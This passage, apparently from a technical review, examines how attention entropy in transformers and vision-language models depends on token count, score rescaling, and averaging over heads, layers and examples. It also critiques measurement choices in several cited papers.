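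Real scores are neither independent nor exactly normal. *DRAMA* (2026) provides a partial check, though it studies a different kind of model, a multimodal diffusion language model, which fills in many words at once over repeated passes. With 2,000 to 3,000 visual tokens, the top 1 per cent of tokens received about 47 per cent of a query's attention, and the top 10 per cent received about 78 per cent. Normally distributed scores would need a σ of about 2.25 to match the first share and about 2.05 to match the second, so the simple model fits approximately. At σ = 1.5, the shares would be only 20 and 59 per cent. Whatever the distribution, the shares in *DRAMA* imply a deficit of at least 1.9 nats.

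Removing tokens lowers raw entropy, just as adding them raises it. If a method dropped two thirds of the tokens at random, raw entropy would fall by about log 3, or 1.10 nats, without a change in any score. In *SinkPruner*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) remove 89 per cent of LLaVA-1.5's visual tokens and keep 96.5 per cent of its performance. They report that filtering tokens before the language model "significantly lowers the entropy of text-visual attention". They take this as a sign that the next step can use attention to choose tokens relevant to the question more confidently. But going from 576 tokens to 64 lowers the maximum possible entropy by 2.20 nats, and removing fewer tokens lowers it by less. Only a fall in entropy larger than the fall in this maximum would suggest that attention to the remaining tokens had become more selective.

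### Splitting patches and adding background

The deficit stays constant when new tokens have the same mix of scores as the old ones, but their mix can differ. For example, a head might attend equally to 36 of 576 patches and ignore the rest. Doubling the picture's width and height would replace each patch with four tokens that share its attention equally. Another option is to surround the original picture with 1,728 tokens of blank background, all of which the head ignores. Both changes produce a total of 2,304 tokens.

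| | Attended tokens | H (nats) | Normalised entropy | Deficit (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 576 tokens | 36 | 3.58 | 0.56 | 2.77 |
| Every patch split in four | 144 | 4.97 | 0.64 | 2.77 |
| 1,728 ignored tokens added | 36 | 3.58 | 0.46 | 4.16 |

After the split, the head attends to the same part of the picture as before. The deficit doesn't change, but raw entropy rises by log 4. Blank tokens around the picture also leave the head's attention unchanged, but in this case raw entropy stays constant and the deficit grows. Normalised entropy rises in the first case and falls in the second.

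No other formula built from H and N can solve this. If a head attends to 36 of 576 tokens, splitting every patch into four makes it attend to 144 of 2,304. Removing 1,728 of the ignored tokens then leaves it attending to 144 of 576. A measure that neither step changed would give the first and last cases the same value, so it could not separate narrow from broad attention even at a fixed token count. The right correction therefore depends on what the extra tokens are. The deficit is better if they divide the same content more finely, and raw entropy is better if they hold material the head ignores.

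Extra tokens in real models partly resemble both cases. *A More Word-like Image Tokenization for MLLMs* (2026) found that the average similarity between tokens of the same modality was 0.38 for visual tokens and 0.04 for text tokens, and it describes the visual sequence as containing many near-duplicates. This resembles splitting, although 0.38 is well below the similarity of 1 that exact copies would have. The attention in *DRAMA* looks more like the case with ignored tokens, since nine tenths of the visual tokens share about a fifth of the attention.

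The splitting example also assumes that four small patches each get the same score as the large one they replace. In a model that places visual tokens next to text, this would increase the image's share of the attention. An image with 20 per cent of the attention would get 50 per cent after the split, because the sum of its exponentiated scores would quadruple.

*When Language Overrules* (2025) suggests that adding tokens can also change the attention scores. It repeated the non-text part of the input 5 and 10 times, which added no information, in models that read audio, time series and graphs. Its text-dominance index rises with the average attention a text token receives relative to a non-text token. If copying tokens left their scores unchanged, such a ratio should stay roughly the same, since all the weights in a row have the same denominator. Yet in the late layers of Qwen2-Audio, the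 index rose from 1.16 to 6.73 and then 8.70. In the graph model, it rose from 0.20 to 0.69 and then 1.35. The copies apparently received lower scores than the originals had, so the repeated block gained much less attention than duplication alone would predict. The experiment did not include images or measure entropy, but it gives reason to doubt that a finer image grid leaves scores unchanged.

### Changing the resolution in VLMs

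The closest experiment in VLMs used image changes similar to the two worked cases. Schild and de Melo (2026), in *Can't Find Waldo*, tested ten models on 1,000 image-question pairs, with each image at scales from 1.5 to 6 times the original. One version enlarged the picture by interpolation, which adds pixels but no detail. Another placed the unchanged picture on a larger white canvas. In a model whose token count follows image size, a canvas 6 times as wide and high produces 36 times as many tokens, unless the model reaches its token limit first, so the entropy ceiling rises by up to 3.58 nats.

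Attention heads in Qwen2-VL-2B do not always ignore blank white canvas added to an image. Schild and de Melo show attention maps in which weight spreads from the picture into the blank area, although the picture is unchanged. They call this attention dilution. They chose these maps from images where the padding had turned a correct answer into a wrong one, so the maps show that dilution occurs but not how common it is. The paper gives no entropy values for this part of its argument, so it is unclear how many nats the padding adds and whether the deficit grows or shrinks.

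The accuracy results suggest that dilution is not the main problem with larger canvases. Padding in one direction adds fewer tokens than padding in both, so it should do less harm if dilution dominated. But accuracy fell by 5 to 18 per cent with one-way padding and by at most 10 per cent with two-way padding. For Pixtral, an open VLM from Mistral, the share of initially correct answers that stayed correct, averaged over scales, was 52 per cent with one-way and 71 per cent with two-way padding of a centred picture. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the shares were almost equal, at 86 and 87 per cent. Schild and de Melo attribute the greater harm from one-way padding to unusual aspect ratios, which give tokens position codes unlike those used in training.

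Some of the lost answers may have little to do with resolution. LLaVA-1.5 shrinks every image to a fixed size, so an enlarged picture should give it nearly the same pixels and exactly the same number of tokens, yet only 75 per cent of its correct answers stayed correct after enlargement. A model this unstable would lose many answers under any small change, and its 25 per cent loss is a useful baseline for the other models. Qwen3-VL-8B kept 87 per cent of its correct answers with two-way padding but 68 per cent with enlargement. Dividing the same content more finely therefore hurt this model more than adding background did, whereas the reverse was true for Pixtral.

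This experiment could easily include the three entropy measures. With the same question and picture throughout, if the deficit stayed constant as the picture was enlarged, that would indicate that attention follows the splitting case. If raw entropy stayed constant as padding was added, that would indicate that the head puts almost no attention on the padding.

### Measurements in text models

Three studies of language models measured entropy as the number of tokens changed. The extra tokens in these studies are words that usually carry new information, so the results do not apply directly to image patches.

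*Not All Tokens Learn Alike* compared the fifth of tokens with the lowest attention entropy in each response with the fifth with the highest, and found that normalising the entropy reversed which group attended farther back. With raw entropy, the high-entropy tokens attended to much more distant positions, but with normalised entropy, the low-entropy tokens attended slightly farther back. The paper attributes the raw result to position, because a token late in a response can attend to more earlier tokens, which raises its maximum possible entropy and also gives it more distant tokens to attend to. Restricting the raw analysis to the first 512 response tokens shrank the difference in distance considerably, and computing entropy from only the 256 largest weights also left little difference.

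The paper treats normalisation as removing this effect of length, but it may introduce the opposite effect. If a head attends equally to ten tokens, its normalised entropy is 0.33 when 1,000 tokens are visible and 0.25 when 9,000 are. Late tokens would then tend to fall into the low-entropy group, which might be why that group appeared to attend farther back. Under all the variants, low-entropy tokens needed fewer positions to accumulate a given share of their attention.

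Wang, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding*, plotted the entropy of every attention head in a model at each position i next to its maximum, log i. The model has 1.1 billion parameters and 704 attention heads, and it receives no explicit information about word order. They trained it on sequences of 2,048 tokens and, before making the plots, adjusted each head's scores by a separate factor so that the model could read 8,000 tokens.

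Most heads had constant entropy at all positions, as if they ignored each new token. In the lower layers, entropy stayed close to its maximum as that maximum rose, as it would if each new token received a roughly equal share of attention. Raw entropy is the fairer measure for the constant heads, and the deficit (the gap below the maximum) is fairer for the heads near the maximum, so no correction suits every head, even within one model. The mean over all heads will rise with length at a rate that depends on the mix of head types. However, these plots compare different words at different positions, so some of the variation could come from the words.

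In *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) removed that problem with a paired design. They took 100 passages and used the last 16 tokens of each as queries. They lengthened the input by adding only earlier text, so the queries and roughly the last 8,000 tokens were identical at every length. Their models have 345 million parameters and were trained on inputs of 8,192 tokens.

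In the model with ordinary attention, mean entropy rose by 2.63 nats, from 4.44 at 8K to 7.07 at 64K, while its ceiling, the log of the token count, rose by 2.08. The effective number of tokens grew fourteenfold, from about 85 to about 1,180, for an input eight times as long. Normalised entropy also rose, from 0.49 to 0.64, and the deficit shrank from 4.57 to 4.02 nats. All three measures therefore indicate that attention became more diffuse, by more than the extra tokens alone would explain if their scores had the same distribution. However, all the longer inputs exceeded the training length, which can itself disturb a model's scores. At 16K, the closest of these to the training length, entropy rose by an average of 0.71 nats, almost exactly the ceiling's rise of 0.69.

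Hu and colleagues also measured two sparse designs, NSA and HiLS, in which each query selects a limited number of text blocks to attend to. Between 8K and 64K tokens, entropy changed by an average of only 0.31 nats for NSA and 0.20 for HiLS. But at 128K, HiLS found a fact hidden in the text in every test, while NSA found it in 9 per cent. In the 64K tests, HiLS ranked the block containing the fact first in at least one layer 98 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent for NSA. Limiting the number of attended tokens keeps entropy steady whether or not the model selects the right ones.

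### Rescaling scores to counter dilution

Dilution follows from the softmax. A token whose score is 5 above all the others gets 70 per cent of the attention among 64 tokens, 21 per cent among 576 and 5 per cent among 2,880. Hu and colleagues cite a more general result from Veličković and colleagues' *Softmax is not Enough* (2025), that attention must become less sharp as tokens are added if scores stay within fixed bounds.

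In *Normalized Attention Without Probability Cage*, Richter and Wattenhofer (2020) showed the same effect in networks before training. The scores are then near zero, so each head outputs close to a plain average of the value vectors. Averaging N unrelated vectors shrinks the result by a factor of about the square root of N. Going from 64 tokens to 576 would make the context's contribution three times weaker, while the token's own content, which bypasses the attention step, keeps its full strength.

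The usual remedy is to multiply the scores by a factor that grows with length. Chiang and Cholak proposed a logarithmic factor in 2022. Nakanishi's Scalable-Softmax (2025) builds one into the formula by replacing the base e with the number of tokens n:

$$a_i = \frac{n^{c x_i}}{\sum_j n^{c x_j}} = \frac{e^{(c \log n)\, x_i}}{\sum_j e^{(c \log n)\, x_j}}$$

Here c is a learned constant. If c is such that nothing changes at 576 tokens, the token that leads by 5 gets 29, 21 and 15 per cent of the attention at the three sizes, instead of 70, 21 and 5. Its share still falls with more tokens, but far more slowly.

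For normally distributed scores, a factor λ changes the approximation to H ≈ log N − λ²σ²/2. Keeping H constant as the token count grows from $N_0$ to N requires

$$\lambda = \sqrt{1 + \frac{2 \log (N/N_0)}{\sigma^2}}$$

Wang and colleagues found by search that their model needed factors of about 1.2, 1.5 and 1.8 to read texts 2, 4 and 8 times the training length. With σ = 1.36, the formula gives 1.32, 1.58 and 1.80. The close match suggests that the factors they found kept entropy roughly constant, though a single σ can't describe 704 heads. At the original length, a factor of 1.8 raised the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 14.6 to 30.4 on a collection of books. Separate factors for each head worked better. Heads with concentrated attention needed larger factors than heads with diffuse attention in the same layer.

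*UltraImage* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) arrives at a similar rule for image generators that produce pictures larger than those they were trained on. These pictures come out blurred, and the researchers hypothesise that the extra tokens dilute attention. Multiplying all attention scores by 1.1 restored detail, but multiplying by 1.2 made parts of the picture inconsistent with one another. The researchers therefore measure each head's entropy and sharpen the low-entropy heads most, which preserves the broad attention that keeps the overall layout coherent.

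Hu and colleagues tested rescaling without retraining the model, using a factor that is 1 for the first 8,192 positions and rises to about 1.2 at 64K. Retrieval of a single fact at 64K rose from 1 to 100 per cent, and the average change in entropy between 8K and 64K fell from 2.64 to 1.31 nats. This is good evidence that dilution was causing many of the failures. On a harder task, following a chain of variables, accuracy rose only from 0 to 21 per cent.

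In the same result, rescaling reversed how the deficit changed with text length, although the model's learned weights were identical. Without rescaling, the deficit shrank by 0.55 nats between 8K and 64K tokens, so by this measure attention became more diffuse. With rescaling, raw entropy rose by at most 1.31 nats while the ceiling rose by 2.08, so the deficit grew by at least 0.77 and attention became more concentrated by the same measure.

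Suppose again that a VLM's scores have σ = 1.5, and that a developer multiplies them by about 1.6 at 2,880 tokens to keep raw entropy at 5.23 nats, the same as with 576 tokens. Normalised entropy then falls from 0.82 to 0.66, and the deficit rises from 1.1 to 2.7. Without rescaling, normalised entropy would have risen to 0.86. Two models that rank the patches identically can therefore have different normalised entropies, and which is higher depends on how each model scales its scores.

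Rescaling by total length creates a further problem in models that place visual tokens next to text. For given scores, dividing the visual weights by their sum normally removes the effect of the surrounding text, but a factor that depends on total length brings it back. If a 1,000-token sequence containing a 576-token image grows to 8,000 tokens as the conversation continues, a factor proportional to log n increases by 30 per cent. The approximation puts the resulting fall in visual entropy at 0.78 nats, although the image and the match between queries and keys are unchanged. Comparing such a model with one that has a fixed scale therefore requires prompts of the same length as well as images with the same number of tokens.

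## What is lost when heads, layers or examples are averaged?

A VLM with 32 layers of 32 heads produces 1,024 attention distributions for every token it generates, and a study has to reduce them to a few numbers. Averaging the heads' attention maps and then computing entropy usually gives a higher value than computing each head's entropy and then averaging, even for the same model, image and number of tokens. The gap depends on how much the heads' distributions differ, so two models can be far apart on one measure and nearly equal on the other.

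### Why averaging the weights first raises entropy

Suppose K heads spread their attention over the same N tokens. Let $p_i^{(k)}$ be the rescaled weight that head k gives to token i, and let m be the average of the heads' distributions:

$$m_i = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_i^{(k)}$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence between head k and this averaged map is

$$D_k = \sum_i p_i^{(k)} \log \frac{p_i^{(k)}}{m_i} = -H(p^{(k)}) - \sum_i p_i^{(k)} \log m_i$$

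Now take the mean of both sides over the heads. The first term on the right becomes minus the per-head entropy. In the second term, the mean of the $p_i^{(k)}$ is $m_i$, so the term becomes $-\sum_i m_i \log m_i$, which is the entropy of the averaged map. Therefore

$$\frac{1}{K} \sum_k D_k = H(m) - \frac{1}{K} \sum_k H(p^{(k)})$$

It remains to show that no $D_k$ is negative. For any positive x, log x is at most x − 1. Leaving out tokens to which the head gives no weight, since they add nothing to the sum,

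$$-D_k = \sum_i p_i^{(k)} \log \frac{m_i}{p_i^{(k)}} \le \sum_i p_i^{(k)} \left( \frac{m_i}{p_i^{(k)}} - 1 \right) = \sum_i m_i - \sum_i p_i^{(k)} \le 1 - 1 = 0$$

So the entropy of the average is at least the average of the entropies, and the two are equal only if all the heads have the same distribution. The gap is the Jensen-Shannon divergence among the heads, a standard measure of how much several distributions differ. It can't exceed log K, because $m_i$ is at least $p_i^{(k)}/K$. For 32 heads, that limit is 3.47 nats.

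Suppose four heads each put all their attention on a different one of four patches. Each head has an entropy of 0. The averaged map gives each patch a quarter of the weight, so its entropy is log 4, or 1.39 nats, the maximum for four patches. Four heads that each spread their attention evenly over the patches would produce the same averaged map.

The average of the heads' entropies and the entropy of their averaged attention map can move in opposite directions. Suppose four heads all start with weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 on the same four patches, so both measures are 0.94 nats. If training then makes each head put all its weight on a different one of these patches, the average per-head entropy falls to 0 while the entropy of the averaged map rises to 1.39 nats. Training would appear to have focused the model's attention by the first measure, but to have made it more diffuse by the second.

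Per-head entropy also loses information. If each of the four heads attends to a single patch, it is 0 whether they all choose the same patch or four different ones. The difference between the entropy of the averaged attention and the mean per-head entropy separates these cases, since it is 0 when the heads choose the same patch and 1.39 nats when they choose four different ones.

In trained models, the gap between the entropy of the averaged attention and the average entropy of the heads varies. Clark and colleagues computed the Jensen-Shannon divergence between pairs of heads in BERT and found that heads in the same layer often had similar distributions, which would keep the gap small. *Adaptively Sparse Transformers* (2019) uses the gap to measure head diversity in translation models with eight heads per layer. Diversity peaked in the middle layers of the encoder. A plot of the entropy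 of head-averaged attention by layer could therefore show a bump in the middle of such an encoder even if the entropy of the individual heads did not change across layers.

Many studies nevertheless average first. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* averages the heads of a layer before computing any of its four versions of entropy, so its robustness checks do not test this choice. The VLM Reliability Probe, a study of whether attention predicts correct answers, also averages heads first.

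### Two image models that look alike after averaging

*Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (Nozawa, Lin and Ng, 2026) measured both entropies in the same models, which are image-only Vision Transformers with 16 heads per layer, not VLMs. The baseline uses DINOv2, which trains image encoders without labels by having a student network learn to match the output of a teacher network.

Nozawa and colleagues added two losses to encourage heads to cover different regions. For each training image, they choose a random box. In the first loss, the student processes the whole image using only the five heads in its last layer that attend most strongly inside the box, and is trained to match the teacher's output for the cropped box. The second loss uses the heads that attend most strongly outside the box, and the teacher processes the image with the box masked.

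They then computed normalised entropy, averaged over the ImageNet validation images:

| Training | Per-head entropy | Entropy of the head-averaged map | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.8841 | 0.9265 | 0.0424 |
| DINOv2 with both focusing losses | 0.7492 | 0.9166 | 0.1674 |
| Difference between the models | 0.1349 | 0.0099 | |

Averaging the heads before computing entropy shrinks the difference in normalized entropy between the two models from 0.135 to 0.010. With 196 patches per image, the per-head values correspond to about 106 effective tokens for the baseline and 52 for the model trained with the new losses. After head averaging, they correspond to 133 and 126. A reader who saw only the head-averaged figures would conclude that the new losses had hardly changed the attention, although the typical head now spreads its attention over about half as many patches.

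The head-averaged map changed even though its entropy barely did. Nozawa and colleagues turned the map into an outline of the foreground by keeping the patches with above-average weight, and compared the outline with human annotations. The map covered about as much of the image as before but fit the objects better, with the overlap score rising from 63.7 to 67.3 per cent on one dataset and from 58.1 to 60.7 per cent on another.

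This result comes from one pair of models with an unusual training objective that rewards heads for covering different regions. Most training methods probably change the gap less. The identity also holds for VLMs, but the size of the effect in them has to be measured separately.

### Heads that give the image different shares of attention

Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Benchmarking of Functional Connectivity Modeling via Structure-Aware Core-Set Selection*, use a transformer to choose representative brain scans. They prove that when heads attend to separate sets of positions, the averaged map has higher entropy than the most concentrated head. The identity above gives a stronger result, because every $D_k$ is then log K and the entropy of the averaged map is exactly the mean per-head entropy plus log K.

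To keep the heads' patterns distinct, Zhan and colleagues replace the plain average with learned weights $w_k$ that add up to one. The proof works for unequal weights as well:

$$H\left( \sum_k w_k\, p^{(k)} \right) \ge \sum_k w_k\, H(p^{(k)})$$

Learned weights therefore reduce the gap only to the extent that they favour a single head or a group of similar heads.

In a VLM that places visual tokens next to text, averaging can unintentionally weight some heads more than others, because heads differ in how much of their attention goes to the image. If a researcher averages the raw attention weights and then rescales them, a head with 50 per cent of its attention on the image counts fifty times as much as a head with 1 per cent.

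Suppose a broad head spreads its visual attention evenly over 100 tokens, while a narrow head puts all of its visual attention on one other token. The results in nats depend on the order of the steps and on which head attends more to the image:

| Order of steps | Broad head 50%, narrow head 1% | Broad head 1%, narrow head 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of each head, then average | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| Rescale each head, average the maps, then entropy | 3.00 | 3.00 |
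| Average the raw weights, rescale, then entropy | 4.61 | 0.19 |

In the last cell, the averaged map has a much lower entropy than the average head. This is consistent with the proof, which compares the map with an average that weights the heads the same way the map does, here 0.09 nats. Averaging first is guaranteed to raise entropy only if each head's visual weights are rescaled beforehand. Otherwise, the result can rise or fall when heads change how much attention they give to the image, even if no head changes how it distributes that attention.

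### Examples, query positions and answer words

The proof holds whether the K distributions come from different heads, images, query positions or words of an answer.

Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, study a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. They warn in their appendix that averaging a batch's attention matrices before computing entropy overestimates the entropy, so they compute it for each query in each example and average last. Santiago Toledo and Martínez likewise compute entropy for every query patch before averaging over patches.

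Gupta and colleagues also interpret their average as the uncertainty about which position receives attention when the query is known. The entropy of the averaged matrix row is that uncertainty when the query is unknown. The difference between the two is the information the query carries about where attention goes, and averaging the rows before computing the entropy counts that information as diffuseness.

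If a head always puts all its attention on the one patch containing the object named in the question, its entropy is 0 for every image. But if the objects' positions across the images cover all 576 patches equally often, averaging the head's attention maps over the images gives a uniform map, with an entropy of 6.36 nats. A head that ignores the image's content and attends equally to every patch would have the same score.

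The dataset-wide maps from Nozawa and colleagues show a milder version of this. Averaged over the validation images, the baseline's heads mostly concentrate around the centre, where the main object in a photograph tends to be. Yet they note that individual heads in this model pick out different content within an image. Averaging over images preserves a head's preference for certain positions but removes much of its response to content.

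Averaging attention over the words of an answer makes entropy depend on the answer's length. If a model names a dog, a ball and a fence in a caption, and its attention moves entirely to each object as it names it, the entropy is 0 at each of the three words. But the entropy of the attention averaged over those words is log 3, or 1.10 nats. With ten objects, it is 2.30 nats. A model that writes fuller captions can therefore appear less focused because it mentions more things.

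When a study averages over several of these at once, the resulting increases in entropy add up. *What do vision-language models see in the context?* averages over both heads and examples before computing entropy, so its values include disagreement between heads and variation between examples as well as the spread within each head.

### What a mean over layers hides

Averaging the entropies of different layers discards their order. Suppose entropy falls through four layers of one model from 5 to 4, 3 and 2 nats, rises from 2 to 5 in a second model, and alternates between 5 and 2 in a third. All three have a mean of 3.5 nats, even though the first pattern would fit a model that attends to the whole image before narrowing its attention, and the second would fit a model that attends first to a detail and then to its surroundings.

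The earlier VLM profile, which fell until about layer 29 and then partly recovered, suggests that real models do not follow a simple trend. The mean for such a model depends on how many layers are in each part of the profile. Training could lower entropy by half a nat in ten layers and raise it by the same amount in ten others, leaving the mean unchanged.

*Tracing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Dynamic Attention Localization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which two VLMs described 500 photographs. It compares the entropy of their attention to the image when they wrote words for real objects and for hallucinated ones. Entropy was lower for real objects in every layer of MiniGPT-4, but in Shikra it was lower in some layers and higher in others. Averaging over Shikra's layers would partly cancel these differences and hide where they occur.

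Averaging the heads within a layer can hide just as much. In the first layer of the model that Gupta and colleagues studied, the three heads had normalised entropies of 0.22, 0.61 and 0.22 on a simple multiplication task. Their mean, 0.35, matches none of them. Even the two heads with equal entropy differed in importance, since disabling one changed the predictions more than disabling any other head in the model, while disabling the other had almost no effect.

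*RealFormer* (2020), which proposes a modified transformer, plots the full distribution of attention entropy for each head in each layer of several BERT models. The distributions cover the tokens of 8,192 texts, and the heads are ordered by median. The plots show that attention in the top three layers tends to be broader in a standard transformer than in the modified one. A single mean could show that the two designs differ, but not which layers account for the difference.

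### Applying softmax twice

Some definitions change the attention weights before computing the entropy. In *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*, Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022) average BERT's attention weights over heads, then apply softmax to the result. They use softmax to obtain a probability distribution, but the averaged weights already form one because they are positive and sum to 1.

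The second softmax flattens the distribution almost completely. Every weight lies between 0 and 1, so its exponential lies between 1 and 2.718, and no token can end up with more than 2.718 times the weight of another. If one of 576 tokens has all the attention, the second softmax leaves it with

$$\frac{e}{e + 575} \approx 0.0047$$

and gives each of the other tokens about 0.0017. The entropy is then 6.3544 nats, compared with 6.3561 for uniform attention. The whole range from one-hot to uniform attention has shrunk from 6.36 nats to about 0.0017. Normalised entropy would be at least 0.9997 for any attention pattern. The range is roughly 1/N nats, so it is wider for short texts, but for 30 tokens it is still only 0.03 out of 3.40.

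A second softmax compresses the range of entropy values, and it can also assign different entropies to attention patterns that were tied. The four-patch distributions 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.466, 0.466, 0.034, 0.034 both have an entropy of about 0.94 nats, but after a second softmax their entropies are 1.346 and 1.364.

Attanasio and colleagues use this entropy to train a detector of hateful text. They reward high entropy so that the model does not judge a sentence by a single word such as "woman". On an English dataset, the method raised one score from 71.0 to 80.1. That score measures how well the model separates hateful from harmless sentences that mention such words. The second softmax does not undermine the result, because uniform attention still has the highest entropy under the altered formula and a separate factor sets the strength of the reward. The second softmax is a problem when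 someone reads the entropy values as a measure of how widely the model attends.

*Should We Attend More or Less?* (Zayed, Mordido and colleagues, 2023) uses the same definition, averaging the entropy over tokens and then summing it over layers. Its experiments sharpen or spread attention by multiplying the attention scores by a factor before the first softmax. On a dataset of tweets, the fairest setting spread attention in BERT and sharpened it in RoBERTa, a related model, and these findings do not depend on the entropy formula. But the paper also plots percentage changes in entropy. Under its written definition, the entropy for a 30-token sentence can change by at most about 0.9 per cent between uniform and one-hot attention, so drastic changes in attention would look negligible in such a plot.

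### Tiny differences in D-LEAF

When entropies differ only in distant decimal places, softmax may have been applied twice. Yang and colleagues report such differences in their work on D-LEAF, a method that uses attention entropy to find unreliable layers while a VLM is writing. To compare real and hallucinated words, they applied "softmax normalization to the attention matrices" and then enlarged the entropy axis a thousandfold because the values were so close. When they compared individual heads, differences appeared "only beyond the fifth decimal place".

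If the matrices already contained attention weights, this was a second softmax. That would explain the small differences well, particularly because the weights on the image add up to less than one in these models. With 20 per cent of the attention on the image, entropy could vary by at most about 0.0007 nats for 32 visual tokens and 0.00004 for 576. However, the paper's pseudocode uses the same symbol for the query-key scores before any softmax. If the matrices contained those scores, one softmax was correct and the differences were small for some other reason. The text does not make clear which the matrices contained. The raw entropy values would help, because values that always stayed close to log N would suggest a second softmax.

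D-LEAF also combines heads, by taking the highest weight that any head in the layer gives to each visual token and computing the entropy of these maxima. Yang and colleagues interpret high entropy as a sign that the layer contains heads with diffuse attention. But four heads that each attend only to a different one of four patches give four equal maxima, as do four heads that each attend evenly to all four patches. After rescaling, both layers have the highest possible entropy, although the first contains only sharply focused heads.

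D-LEAF's rule for choosing layers differs between the text and the pseudocode. In the text, the method tracks the lowest entropy so far and corrects any layer that exceeds it. The pseudocode starts this minimum at infinity and replaces it only when a layer's entropy is higher, which never happens. Followed literally, it would correct every layer in the permitted range, whatever its entropy. This may only be a slip in the pseudocode, but it leaves the role of entropy unclear.

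An experiment that should clarify that role has a similar problem. Yang and colleagues combined entropy with a measure of how much attention the image receives:

$$\text{score} = \alpha \cdot \text{entropy} - (1 - \alpha) \cdot \text{attention to the image}$$

They conclude that entropy alone works best. In this formula, entropy alone is α = 1, and at that setting 32.0 per cent of LLaVA's captions contained a hallucinated object. With attention to the image alone (α = 0), the figure was 20.6 per cent. Either the formula or the table has the two weights reversed, or attention to the image was the better guide.

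In the main test, D-LEAF reduced the share of LLaVA's captions with a hallucinated object from 47.1 to 23.4 per cent. Its correction replaces most of the visual attention of the weakest heads in a layer with that of the head that attends most to the image. This might help even if entropy contributed little to the choice of layers.

### An index with two opposite readings

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Demystify Self-Attention in Vision Transformers from a Semantic Perspective*, define an "attention focus index" for a 24-layer image-only model. They describe it as the average information entropy of a head's attention. Before computing it, they apply min-max scaling to the attention weights, which subtracts the smallest weight from each and divides by the difference between the largest and smallest. The scaled values run from 0 to 1 but generally don't add up to 1.

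This scaling removes the difference between strong and weak preferences. Weights of 0.26, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.24 and weights of 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 and 0 both become 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Before scaling, their entropies are 1.386 and 1.040 nats, but any index computed from the scaled values alone is the same for both. When attention is exactly uniform, the scaling divides zero by zero.

The paper also interprets the index in two opposite ways. It first states that a larger index means attention to fewer patches, but a page later it takes the high index in the early layers as broad attention and the subsequent drop as focus. The later reading agrees with ordinary entropy and with the paper's description of its sample heat maps. The earlier one fits the printed formula better, because the formula adds negative logarithms without multiplying each by its probability, so the index grows as more weights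 approach zero. But taken literally, the formula is infinite for every non-uniform map, since the smallest weight always becomes 0.

The index falls steeply in the early layers and rises slightly towards the end. If a higher index means narrower attention, then attention broadens and later narrows a little. If a higher index means broader attention, the opposite happens.

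## Can training change entropy without changing what the model looks at?

Training can raise or lower a head's attention entropy by scaling its scores, without changing the order in which the head ranks the visual tokens. Two versions of a model can therefore differ in entropy even if a study gives them the same image as the same number of tokens and computes entropy separately for each head.

### One multiplier, the same ranking

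Suppose a head gives four patches the scores 3, 2, 1 and 0, and training multiplies all four by a factor β. The ratio between two weights becomes

$$\frac{p_i}{p_j} = e^{\beta (s_i - s_j)}$$

For any positive β, the patch with the higher score keeps the higher weight. The factor only changes how much higher that weight is:

| β | Weights | H (nats) | Effective tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.455, 0.276, 0.167, 0.102 | 1.25 | 3.5 |
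| 1 | 0.644, 0.237, 0.087, 0.032 | 0.95 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 0.865, 0.117, 0.016, 0.002 | 0.46 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0.99995, rest near 0 | 0.0005 | 1.0 |

Researchers often describe the same change as a temperature, which is 1/β. A high temperature flattens attention and a low one sharpens it.

Entropy always falls as β grows, unless all the scores are equal. With $Z = \sum_j e^{\beta s_j}$, the entropy is log Z minus β times the attention-weighted mean score. The derivative of log Z with respect to β is that mean score, and the derivative of the mean score is the attention-weighted variance of the scores. The two terms containing the mean cancel, which leaves

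$$\frac{dH}{d\beta} = -\beta \, \mathrm{Var}_p(s)$$

Changing the scale still affects the model. At β = 2, the head takes 87 per cent of its visual output from the top patch instead of 64 per cent. Later layers then receive different inputs and may rank the patches differently, so the ranking is guaranteed to stay the same only for one head with fixed inputs.

Training can change which patch gets the most attention in a map averaged over heads, even if every head ranks the patches as before. Suppose one head gives three patches scores of 1, 0 and 0 before the softmax, and another gives them 0, 1.5 and 0. In the averaged map, the second patch gets 45 per cent of the attention and the first gets 37 per cent. If training triples the first head's scores, the first patch gets 53 per cent and the second gets 37 per cent.

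### How training sets the scale

Because a score is a dot product, it depends on the lengths of the query and the key and the angle between them:

$$s_i = \frac{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert k_i \rVert \cos\theta_i}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Here d is the number of dimensions in each vector. Govindarajan, Sidén and colleagues (2026) point out in *QUEST* that the two lengths have different effects. The query's length multiplies every score in the row, so doubling it is the same as setting β to 2. A key's length affects only its own token's score. If the second patch's key doubles in length, its score rises from 2 to 4 and overtakes the first patch's score. Lengthening the keys rescales the whole row only if they all grow by the same factor.

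Learned matrices produce the queries and keys, so the size of the matrices' entries partly determines the scale of the attention scores. If training increases the entries of both matrices by 20 per cent and the inputs stay the same, the scores grow by 44 per cent.

Govindarajan and colleagues describe how this growth can reinforce itself. When a token's information helps reduce the training loss, its key and the query that attends to it tend to grow. The token then receives more attention, while the other tokens receive less attention and smaller updates. In practice, scale and ranking can therefore change together, and a fall in entropy does not show how much each contributed.

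Weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at each training step, has the opposite effect. Shrinking both matrices by 10 per cent would reduce the scores by 19 per cent and raise entropy. Direct evidence is harder to find. In *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 1.2 billion parameters at five strengths of weight decay. Stronger decay left more weights near zero and reduced the variance of the last layer's output, but they don't report attention entropy for these runs.

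### Entropy collapse

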